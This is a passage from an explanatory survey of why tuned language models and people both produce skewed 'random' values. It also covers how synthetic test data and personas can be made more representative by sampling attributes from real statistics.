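The formula also explains why raising the temperature is an imperfect remedy. In the middle column, a temperature of 3 would cancel the power of 3 and restore the original shares of the three cities, but it would also weaken the quality term. With β at 0.25, training cuts the odds of an answer whose quality is one point lower to about 2 percent of what they would otherwise be. At a temperature of 3, the odds fall only to 26 percent, so the model gives many more bad answers.

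Zhang and colleagues checked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those datasets contains ratings by GPT-4, so the bias is not limited to human raters.

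These results support a positive α but do not give a value for γ. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token in long replies, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Equally correct replies may also differ in quality, since a typical reply may be clearer.

Typicality bias cannot account for all of Ansari's results either. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes the most likely answer even more likely but never changes the order of the answers. In 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs, the base and tuned models had different most likely answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely answer changed from 17, at 18 percent, to 15, at 99 percent. Some of these changes could come from the different prompt formats, or from base models whose probabilities were nearly equal. The almost complete loss of multiples of ten is harder to explain that way, and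 suggests that tuning also taught the models which numbers look random.

### Concentration as the correct solution

In the derivation above, the tuned model is the exact optimum, so better training would not remove the concentration. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend this point to rewards of any kind. For any two answers, the constant *Z* cancels and leaves:

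*p*(*y*₁) / *p*(*y*₂) = [*b*(*y*₁) / *b*(*y*₂)] × exp([*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)] / β)

Tiny differences in reward can therefore greatly change how likely an answer is. With β at 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally typical alternative. This could also explain how a model's most likely answer changes during tuning. If a base model is five times as likely to produce one number as another, and β is 0.01, a reward advantage of just 0.016 for the second number makes the two equally likely, and a larger advantage makes the second more likely. A reward model could easily have such a small bias unintentionally.

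When the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1 and the answers keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. A correct answer that was rare among the correct answers before training stays rare among them, because it earns the same reward as the others.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random starts. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio, so the complete collapse suggests that the training process itself concentrates the outputs somewhat.

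The researchers then changed the reward. Good answers that the base model rarely gave received a bonus just large enough to cancel their disadvantage:

bonus for *y* = β [log *b*(*z*) − log *b*(*y*)]

Here *z* is a good answer that the base model gives often, and the reward for every good answer starts from the reward for *z*. With the bonus, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and the model still learned the required format. Ordinary training collapsed with either direction of the KL divergence, and the bonus helped with both. The direction had usually been suspected as the cause of the collapse, since comparing the tuned model with the base model gives a different penalty from the reverse comparison.

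*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the reward term instead. On this account, maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and the KL penalty only limits this effect, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which lowers the reward for common outcomes relative to rare ones. The two accounts differ over the role of the penalty, but both call for a change to the training objective, which is only possible for developers who train their own generator.

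### Which stage of training is responsible

Tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example instructions with answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies, often through direct preference optimisation. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Typicality bias and reward differences arise mainly in the later stages, so they cannot explain any concentration on a few values already present after supervised fine-tuning.

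Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to preference optimisation. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group of similar wording. For Zephyr, a model built on a Mistral base model, the share was 0 percent before tuning, 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 percent after preference optimisation. The result depends on the training recipe, because the share for another model, Tülu 3, was only 0.5 percent after its last training stage.

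Parikh reached the opposite conclusion using the one-word prompts from the survey of 105 models. Three families of open models are available in a version from each training stage, and Parikh sampled every version 20 times per prompt. In the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the survey's most common answer rose from 23 to 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning. It was 58 percent after preference optimisation and 57 percent after reinforcement learning.

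Even Zhang and colleagues, whose theory concerns preference ratings, found a large early fall in diversity. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 continue poems and measured diversity as 100 percent minus the average similarity of the continuations. The table compares the three studies. Higher numbers mean more variety in the first three rows and less in the last.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
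|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh: entropy of one-word answers, OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Parikh: entropy of one-word answers, Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues: diversity of poems, Tülu 3 70B | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Liu: questions with ten similar answers, Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Much of the disagreement could come from Liu's measure, which counts only complete agreement. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 20 percent of the time before tuning, 70 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 95 percent after preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning produces the larger increase, but the chance of getting the favourite answer ten times in a row rises from almost zero to 3 percent and then to 60 percent. A count of unanimous questions would therefore make preference optimisation look like the larger step. The evidence suggests that supervised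 fine-tuning narrows default values the most, at least in the open models that researchers can inspect. Preference optimisation then narrows them further, by an amount that varies with the training recipe and the task and was substantial in the poems.

The size of the first step is somewhat uncertain because base models often fail to answer. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model gave to a short list of likely answers in each category. The base models already ranked the survey's most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not increase the number of categories in which that answer came first, but its average share of the probability rose from 44 to 58 percent. With everyday words, tuning seems mostly to strengthen favourites the base model already had, whereas Ansari found that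 the favourite often changed with numbers.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by controlling the fine-tuning data. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they would later ask about or used the images they expected to see. The tuned model still produced certain images most often, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 percent, and the model did not adopt a deliberately odd metaphor, "time is a sandwich".

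Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a default but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the claim that it can't introduce one, because the model did learn the odd image for time once the training data contained the same example five to seven times. Parikh found a possible case of fine-tuning introducing a default in a real model. Asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and it is the most frequent output of a simulated random-word tool in that data. This is only a correlation, and with 199 replies, the base model could still have up to about a 1.5 percent chance of answering "serendipity".

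A generator trained without RLHF may therefore still have strong defaults. Base models offer more variety but follow instructions less reliably. In Ansari's test, the base version of gemma-3-1b had only a 34 percent chance of giving a valid number from 1 to 30, even with two worked examples.

However, fine-tuning does not always make a model settle on a few values. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, but can also move a model with either problem closer to a target. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's survey show how much later training can change a model's answers. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2, which was developed from the same base model through further training, did so in seven.

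## Why people are poor sources of random values too

Choosing a dataset's names, ages and account balances by hand would replace the generator's default values with human ones. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people produce random values and have found consistent habits in both single choices and lists.

### Picking a single value

For a 1976 paper, the Yale psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for "the first number that comes to mind between 0 and 9" and pooled the answers with those of three earlier studies. Ansari reports that 28.4 percent of the 1,770 people in the combined sample chose 7, nearly three times the 10 percent that an even spread would give.

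People's preference for 7 depends on the range they choose from, so it is not simply a liking for the number. In a follow-up that Leslie describes in *Catch-up service*, people were offered the numbers 6 to 15, again ten options, and only 17 percent chose 7. In the twenties, 27.7 percent of people chose 27, but in the seventies only 15.5 percent chose 77. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that people arrive at 7 by ruling out 0 and 1 as too close to the end of the range, 5 as a familiar midpoint, and the other digits as members of obvious groups such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9. On the same account, 77 looks trite. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive explanation with a cultural one.

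People also favour some options over others when they choose positions instead of numbers. Falk, Falk and Ayton (2009), in *Subjective Patterns of Randomness and Choice*, asked students to mark one cell in a grid of five rows and five columns. Two random choices would match 4 percent of the time. Students told to choose at random matched each other about four times as often, and opponents found students who were trying to hide about two and a half times as often as chance would predict. Most students chose the centre or a cell diagonally next to it.

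A random process could have produced any single choice in these experiments, so the bias shows only when many people's choices are combined. Falk and colleagues give the example of the British National Lottery of January 14, 1995, when 133 players shared the jackpot because they had all chosen 7, 17, 23, 32, 38 and 42. Four weeks later, only one player had the winning numbers, 1, 7, 37, 38, 42 and 46, which include an endpoint of the range and two consecutive numbers.

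Falk and colleagues also cite research in which both the writers and the takers of multiple-choice tests avoided the first and last answer positions. The generators that Zhao and colleagues tested also favoured the middle positions, so having human experts place the answers could leave a skew in the same direction.

### Writing a list

People who write a list can see or remember their earlier choices, which leads to different errors. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected studies in which people made up the results of coin tosses or similar two-way sequences. On average, people switched outcomes between 56 and 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Wagenaar's 1972 review had already found that people repeat outcomes too rarely, and *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* cites it for a second error, that people make the totals of heads and tails too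 close to equal.

The shortage of repeats is more striking with digits. In an experiment by Boland and Hutchinson, 458 students each wrote 25 random digits, and 70 percent of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row. Only 8 percent of truly random 25-digit sequences would have no such repeats (0.9 to the power of 24).

People's favourite numbers also vary with their age and the range they choose from. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, analysed lists by 134 adults who had each produced 100 numbers from 1 to 10. The adults slightly favoured the lower half of the range, choosing numbers from 1 to 5 an average of 51.3 times out of 100, and they especially favoured 1, 2 and 3. Children leaned slightly towards the higher numbers with the same range, but they favoured 1 to 3 when the range was 1 to 7.

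A list written by a person can thus contain each value about equally often, even though each entry depends on the ones before it. This dependence is harmless in many datasets, because the evaluator scores each item separately and can shuffle the items. It matters when the order is part of the test, as in a patient's successive blood-pressure readings or the answer key of an exam.

### A mistaken idea of chance, and a short memory

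People may switch too often because they have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. Falk and Konold compared studies in which people judged sequences rather than producing them, and the sequences people rated as most random also switched about 60 percent of the time. In another experiment they cite, people were more likely to judge a string random if another person had written it than if it really was random. A human reviewer might therefore prefer a list that someone made up to a properly random one.

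Another explanation is limited working memory. The psychologist Yaakov Kareev proposed that people try to keep the outcomes balanced but can only do so over the few they remember. A simple model shows how this produces extra switches. Suppose someone keeps heads and tails exactly equal within every block of *m* tosses and arranges each block at random. The share of tosses that differ from the one before is then:

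P(switch) = 1/2 + 1/(2*m*)

This gives 62.5 percent for blocks of four and about 58 percent for blocks of six, close to what people do.

Other researchers argue the opposite, that remembering earlier answers makes people less random, since people produce more random sequences when something distracts them from those answers. Their sequences are also more random in competitive games where being predictable loses them points. Falk and Konold reconcile the two views by noting that unlimited memory would allow perfect balance and no memory would make every choice independent, while human memory lies between these extremes.

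When requests are independent, a model has no memory of its earlier answers, but those answers can still be badly skewed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a model that answered 7 in 97 percent of calls for a random number from 1 to 10. Independence and an even spread are separate requirements, and independent requests meet only the first, which people writing lists tend to fail.

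### How digits expose invented data

Because these habits are hard to suppress, investigators use them to look for fabricated numbers. In a study by Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), *Data Fabrication*, people tried to invent random three-digit lottery numbers. Among the 8,280 digits they produced, 1, 2 and 3 were the most common and 5 was the least common.

Beber and Scacco (2012) applied the idea to elections in *What the Numbers Say*. If polling stations report several hundred votes each, the last digit of an honest count is practically random, so all ten digits should appear about equally often. They did in the results from 5,976 wards in Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election. In Plateau state's results from Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, the last digits were clearly uneven, with too many zeros.

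Innocent rounding could also produce extra zeros. Beber and Scacco argue against this explanation because rounded totals would often disagree with the sum of the parties' votes, and the suspicious wards did not have more of these errors than other wards. They suggest that officials chose a round total first and then invented party votes to fit it. But the result does not match the laboratory findings very well. The people inventing lottery numbers had avoided 0 in the last place, and the Nigerian results contained no shortage of repeated digits. Without the zeros, the digits were no longer significantly uneven.

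The better-known test uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. Medzihorsky, in *Election Fraud*, gives the formula:

P(first digit = *d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The law works best for quantities that range from very small to very large, such as the populations of towns. It fails for the ages of bank customers, because the only adult ages below 100 that start with 1 are 18 and 19. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) criticises its use on elections, since results without fraud need not follow it either.

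The last-digit test makes weaker assumptions, but according to Beber and Scacco, it is unreliable when the values fall within a narrow range (a standard deviation below about 10) or when many of them have only one or two digits. It also assumes that nobody has a legitimate reason to round. Real salaries and prices often end in 0 or 9, so a synthetic dataset without this pattern would be less realistic.

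Passing the test proves little about coverage. If a generator gave a bank's customers every age from 35 to 64 equally often, all ten last digits would be equally common, but the dataset would contain nobody under 35 or over 64.

### Where people and models agree

Two studies compared models with published data on people. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks*, collected 10,000 digit sequences from GPT-3.5 and compared them with sequences from 37 people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models to simulate coin tosses. The models in both studies are now old. The table combines the results of these studies with those for single numbers.

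| Habit | Chance | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 7 from ten numbers | 10% | 28% | 97% in one tuned model |
| Starting a series of tosses with heads | 50% | about 80% | 81 to 100% |
| Switching between heads and tails | 50% | about 60% | about 70% in most models |
| Writing the same digit twice in a row | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Following a digit with the next one up | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
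| Following a digit with the next one down | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

In the first four rows, models have the same bias as people, but more strongly. In the last two rows, people tend to count up or down, while GPT-3.5 did so less often than chance. GPT-3.5 also used all ten digits almost equally (9.9 to 10.3 percent each), so counting its digits would not have revealed the missing repeats.

The evidence on whether people avoid round numbers is mixed. Kubovy and Psotka's account does not mention this habit, so Ansari treats it as specific to tuned models. But *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) mentions a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. People may avoid round numbers when they want to seem random, even though they favour them when reporting their own ages.

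Models differ in how strongly they avoid round numbers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured how often models preferred one option to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose multiples of ten only 37 percent of the time, but most of the models tested showed no preference. The human pattern also fails to hold for the midpoint, which models hardly avoid.

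Culture or language may affect both people's and models' choices. Researchers have found the human preference for 7 in at least Europe and the US. Coronado-Blázquez sent models the same request in seven languages. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34 percent of the time in Japanese.

### Many writers and one generator

Some human habits differ from person to person. In an early experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 13 people each wrote at least 2,520 digits. All of them clearly favored some digits over others, but which digits they favored varied. Mosimann and colleagues also found no strong correlations between people's choices. Individual preferences like these tend to cancel out when many people contribute to a dataset.

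Suppose *k* writers each supply an equal part of *n* values. Each writer has a personal probability *p* of choosing a certain value, such as London as a customer's city, and σ is the standard deviation of *p* across writers. If the writers are a random sample and each choice is independent, the variance of London's share in the dataset is:

Var(share) = σ²/*k* + mean[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n*

The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first shrinks only with more writers. Say the writers choose London 10 percent of the time on average, which is also the target, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The typical error in London's share would be:

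| Writers | Values in total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

A generator with a fixed prompt is a single writer, however many items it produces.

Pooling answers from many writers does not remove the habits they share. As a group, the 1,770 people in the number studies chose 7 far too often, so the total variation distance between their answers and an even spread is at least 0.18. For the model that answered 7 in 97 percent of calls, the distance is at least 0.87. A large group of people would therefore be a much better source of random digits than this model, but still a poor one.

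Combining generators from different laboratories helps less than combining people, because models share more habits with each other than people do. Parikh gave each model one vote per category, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Ninety-two percent of the models' votes went to answers that some person had also given, so the models used a small part of the human range.

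The models in *Bouba Beats Kiki*, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, all tended to prefer names that start with a vowel and names with soft sounds. Generating some of the data with a second company's model might therefore diversify a dataset's numbers more than its names.

### Similar answers from different causes

Models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up human habits from it. Coronado-Blázquez argues that they did not simply learn which numbers are common. If they had, they would usually answer 1, as Benford's law suggests, but they rarely did, except for Gemini 2.0 in Japanese. They may instead have learned how people answer when asked for a random number, which would fit Ansari's untested suggestion that the habits come from the tuning data.

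Even if models learned from people to switch too often between heads and tails, they may do so through a different process. Limited working memory is an unlikely cause, since a model writing 20 coin tosses has all the earlier ones in its input. To test whether models were reciting memorised sequences, Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models the beginnings of sequences they had generated. The continuations matched the originals only about half the time, as chance would predict. Llama 3 was a partial exception, because 97 percent of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads.

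Other results look even less human. When Llama 3 wrote the tosses without spaces between the letters, its switching rate fell from 65 to 38 percent, so it switched too rarely instead of too often. The order of words in the request also had opposite effects on people and Qwen 2. In earlier research, 87 percent of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67 percent did when they mentioned tails first. For Qwen 2, the figures were 47 and 91 percent.

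A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it picks a number. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which included suggestions to use dice, the digits of pi or the current time, but often ended with a choice based on instinct. The number chosen in the reasoning often differed from the one in the final answer.

These differences affect which remedies a designer can borrow from psychology. Distraction and competition make people's choices more random, but these effects depend on human memory and motivation. They give little reason to expect that prompting a generator to imagine an opponent will make its choices more random.

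## Choosing the values outside the model

The most direct way to keep default values out of a dataset is to have an ordinary program choose the details and leave only the writing to the language model. For a test of a banking assistant, a program might randomly pick a retired 71-year-old woman from Leeds with £340 in her account. The model is then prompted to write a message from that customer. It has to follow only one concrete instruction per item and doesn't have to reproduce proportions across a thousand calls, which the models tested by Zhao and colleagues could not do.

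Answer positions are the easiest case. The generator writes one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the program puts them in order. For 1,000 questions, a shuffled list with 250 of each letter spreads the correct answers evenly across the four positions. Only questions with options such as "both A and B" need care, because the meaning of those options depends on the order.

### An early version for training data

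Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, used this approach to make training data for text classifiers. Their plain prompt asked ChatGPT for a New York Times article on a given topic. Their other prompt also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and continent, which a program picked at random for each article.

An automatic classifier placed 68 percent of the articles generated with the plain prompt in North America and 0.7 percent in Africa. With the random attributes, the articles were spread roughly evenly across continents, and a hand check of 100 articles gave a similar result. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so the even spread was a chosen target and did not make the articles more realistic.

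Models trained on the more varied articles sorted real news by topic with 81.3 percent accuracy, up from 75.5 percent. When the researchers fixed one attribute and varied the others, accuracy usually fell. These results concern training, so they don't show that the method produces better tests.

The experiment also had weaknesses that matter for tests. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and people only picked the best ones, so the options could still reflect the model's defaults. Random attributes also barely increased the variety of words. The generated news articles contained 21,400 different words with random attributes and 20,600 without, compared with 70,800 in the real articles.

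### From a source to a finished item

The designer first chooses a source for the frequencies, such as a census table, a bank's customer records or a set of quotas. Many researchers skip this step. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people. Of these studies, 43 percent targeted an undefined general population, and only 35 percent discussed whether the personas were representative.

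A random number generator produces realistic frequencies only if it draws from a realistic distribution. NVIDIA's *Person Sampling in Data Designer*, the documentation for a data-generation tool, describes two ways to create synthetic people. One uses Faker, a program that makes up names and addresses without regard to real demographics, and the other draws from census-based records. Faker is adequate for checking that software runs, but a designer who wants realistic customers needs the census-based records.

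The program then draws the attributes and puts them in the prompt. For example, *Patient-Zero* creates synthetic patients by drawing age group, sex, habits and other traits from prevalence figures, rejecting impossible combinations by rule, and then having a language model write the patient's profile.

Rejecting records can change the frequencies, though. Suppose half the patients are men and the program marks 10 percent of all patients as pregnant, regardless of sex. Discarding the pregnant men removes five records in every 100, and pregnancy falls to five of the remaining 95, or 5.3 percent. Drawing sex first and then marking 20 percent of the women as pregnant keeps the overall rate at 10 percent.

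An inserted value can also change an item's correct answer. Yu and colleagues removed subtopics that fitted more than one label, such as the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which could belong under either "economy" or "international business". In a test, a model could be marked wrong for giving a reasonable answer to such an item.

The next step is to check that the generated text matches the chosen values. A program can search for the name, city and balance, but the text may only imply an age, as when a person meant to be 71 mentions her final school exams. *Patient-Zero* uses fixed rules to check things like dates, arithmetic and normal ranges, and a language model to find contradictions that are hard to express as rules. It rewrites only the sections that fail, up to a set number of attempts.

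A failed item should keep its values when the model rewrites it. If the program drew a new customer instead, the dataset would lose the kinds of customer that the generator often fails to write about correctly. For the same reason, the designer should count the items that still fail after the last attempt.

Finally, the designer logs the random seed, the starting number from which the program computes all its draws (unrelated to the seed file in Bloom). The log should also include the source table and its date, the values for each item, the prompt and the model version. Anyone can then reproduce the list of customers, even if the model words their messages differently.

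### Matching each attribute is not enough

Drawing each attribute separately can cause the same fault as batch generation, the right shares in the wrong combinations. The frequencies of a single attribute are its marginal distribution, and the frequencies of the combinations are the joint distribution. In this invented example, 70 percent of a bank's customers are under 65 and 70 percent are working:

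| Customer | Real customers | Age and work drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, working | 66% | 49% |
| Under 65, retired | 4% | 21% |
| 65 or over, working | 4% | 21% |
| 65 or over, retired | 26% | 9% |

Both columns have the same marginal distributions, so an audit of age alone or work alone would find a total variation distance of 0. For the combinations, the distance is 0.34. The dataset has five times too many early retirees and about a third of the older retirees it needs. To get the combinations right, the program has to draw work from the frequencies for the age it has already drawn:

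P(age, work) = P(age) × P(work given age)

With more attributes, the full table of combinations soon becomes too large. South Korea's 17 provinces, two sexes and the 81 ages from 19 to 99 give 2,754 combinations. Adding 2,120 occupations raises that to about 5.8 million, and no statistical office publishes reliable figures for each combination.

### How NVIDIA built its Korean personas

A probabilistic graphical model gets around this by linking only the attributes that depend directly on each other. The program draws each attribute using the values of those that lead to it, which statisticians call its parents:

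P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = P(*x*₁ given its parents) × … × P(*x*ₖ given its parents)

Several small tables can then replace one enormous table. The price is an assumption of independence wherever the designers leave out a link.

The chipmaker NVIDIA used such a model for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million imaginary adults with seven short descriptions each. According to Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), the population figures come from Korea's official statistics service and the names from its Supreme Court. The graphical model supplies the demographic details, and Google's language model Gemma-4-31B writes the descriptions.

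In *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, Meyer and Corneil describe the process NVIDIA uses for all seven countries in the collection. A program draws five personality scores from a bell curve and converts each into a short description, such as a preference for routine. The graphical model then draws a demographic record. Meyer and Corneil warn that without this model, the program could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. One call to a language model adds a cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and another turns everything into descriptions of the person in different settings, such as at work or on holiday.

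The dataset's documentation discloses some of the relationships between traits that the data leave out. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which covers an extended version of the Korean data, states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently. A woman's chances of being an engineer can therefore reflect her sex and her engineering degree, but not any effect specific to women with engineering degrees. For the Japanese version, NVIDIA assumes that occupation does not depend on education among people of the same sex and prefecture.

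### What an audit of the combinations found

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the Korean dataset with official statistics and found that the marginal distributions of age, sex and province matched very closely. Province shares, for example, differed by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, also found a close match for these three attributes in combination, though how close depended on which official statistics they used.

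Combinations that involved occupation were much worse. The table gives the share of women in six of the nine occupation groups that Bae examined:

| Occupation group | Official statistics | Nemotron-Personas-Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% |
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Professionals | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Elementary occupations, such as cleaning | 51.4% | 42.7% |
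| Clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |

The dataset has two to three times as many women as it should in the most male-dominated occupational groups, and too few in those where women are the majority. Bae measured the link between sex and occupation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.36 in the official statistics and 0.21 in the dataset.

Bae had defined failure as a ratio below 0.7, but the result depends on how one groups the dataset's 2,120 job titles. With labels that Bae had reviewed by hand, the ratio was 0.71 to 0.73, just above the threshold. The flattening appeared with both sets of labels, and the excess of women in male-dominated jobs remained after adjusting for age.

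Other combinations failed by wider margins. In the official survey of recent Korean graduates, 83 percent of those with education degrees work in professional jobs, compared with 40 percent of the dataset's education graduates. Restricting the dataset to graduates aged 23 to 26, to match the survey more closely, widened the gap. Military service was the clearest failure. Service is compulsory for Korean men, and Bae estimates that 26 to 29 percent of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. In the dataset, the share was 1.1 percent for men aged 19 to 25 and peaked at 1.7 percent for men in their early thirties.

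Names fared better, because NVIDIA had drawn them from a table that combined name, sex and birth year. Of the people born before 1950, 14 percent had old-fashioned names, compared with 0.25 percent of those born from 1990 to 2007. The combination of sex and marital status also matched official figures to within three percentage points.

The documented assumption does not fully explain the failures, because a graphical model can leave out the joint effect of sex and field of study and still reproduce the overall share of women in each occupation. Bae could not tell whether the flattening came from a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, the sampling software or the language model. The problem also varies by country. In the US dataset, the share of women among construction labourers was 46.5 percentage points too high. None of the six French occupation groups was far off, although broad groups like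 these can hide errors.

### When the model supplies the rest of the person

Even a correct demographic record leaves most of a person undescribed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a language model fills in more of the rest. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census data, with age, sex, race and state sampled jointly, and made four versions of each:

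- The basic version contained only the four census attributes.
- The objective version added facts such as income, education and occupation, most of which a model chose from fixed lists.
- The subjective version also added model-written traits such as political views, habits and lifestyle.
- The descriptive version was a free-form biography that a model wrote from the four census attributes.

A language model then read each persona and chose a candidate in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and voted, the basic version came closest to the real 2024 results. The simulated results shifted towards the Democrats as the model supplied more detail, and with the free-form biographies, every state voted Democratic. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

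The demographic sampling was the same in all four versions, so it cannot explain the drift. Li and colleagues also had six models vote using personas written by the others and found a similar pattern, which suggests that much of the bias is in the personas. However, another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right when it voted in the 2020 election using only the basic personas, so the direction isn't universal.

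The biographies were also unusually cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. In other questions, as the personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare these choices with, but a banking test that used similar personas as customers would probably include too few people struggling with debt.

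More detail can also make personas more realistic. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that richer and more realistic profiles brought simulated personality scores closer to those of people. However, they measured personality scores, not votes, and some of the profiles came from outside sources instead of a model's own additions. It is safer for a test designer to take any detail that could affect the tested model's answer from data, and to ask the generator for only the background the item needs.

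### Defaults, stereotypes and missing statistics

The generator still fills in any details that the program does not set. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a bank of 743,010 personas from 177 countries, is balanced on gender and on attitudes to AI because its designers fixed those shares. But its personas are younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and students and technology workers are especially common. An automatic judge approved 95.5 percent of the candidate personas, so it did not prevent this skew.

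Fixing one attribute can also make the others more stereotyped. When Perez and colleagues asked for conservative users, they got men who golf and watch Fox News. A dataset can therefore have the right number of older women and still give nearly all of them the same hobbies and worries. Song and Hong cite earlier research in which simulated members of a group varied less than real ones.

NVIDIA prompts the model to avoid stereotypes, but Meyer and Corneil do not report how well this works. A designer can get more control by drawing the hobbies and worries as well. The generator can also write the item with a placeholder for the name, which the program fills in afterwards, so that the name cannot influence the story. This works less well for age, which often should influence the story.

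Some attributes have no official statistics. NVIDIA left gender, as distinct from sex, out of the Korean dataset because it found no comprehensive public figures. Surveys can fill some of these gaps. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a way to resample personas so that their answers to psychological questionnaires match people's. On a questionnaire not used for the resampling, the resampled personas were also closer to people than an existing persona set was, with a distance from human answers of 0.42 compared with 0.48. If there is no suitable survey either, the designer has to choose the shares by judgement and say so in the dataset's documentation.

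### Realistic shares or enough rare cases

When a synthetic dataset has collapsed, covering more kinds of people tends at first to make it match the population better too. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a method that searches for generator code whose personas cover as wide a range of traits as possible. The resulting personas covered more of the human range than ordinary generated personas did, and also matched human frequencies better, because the ordinary ones had clustered around the average.

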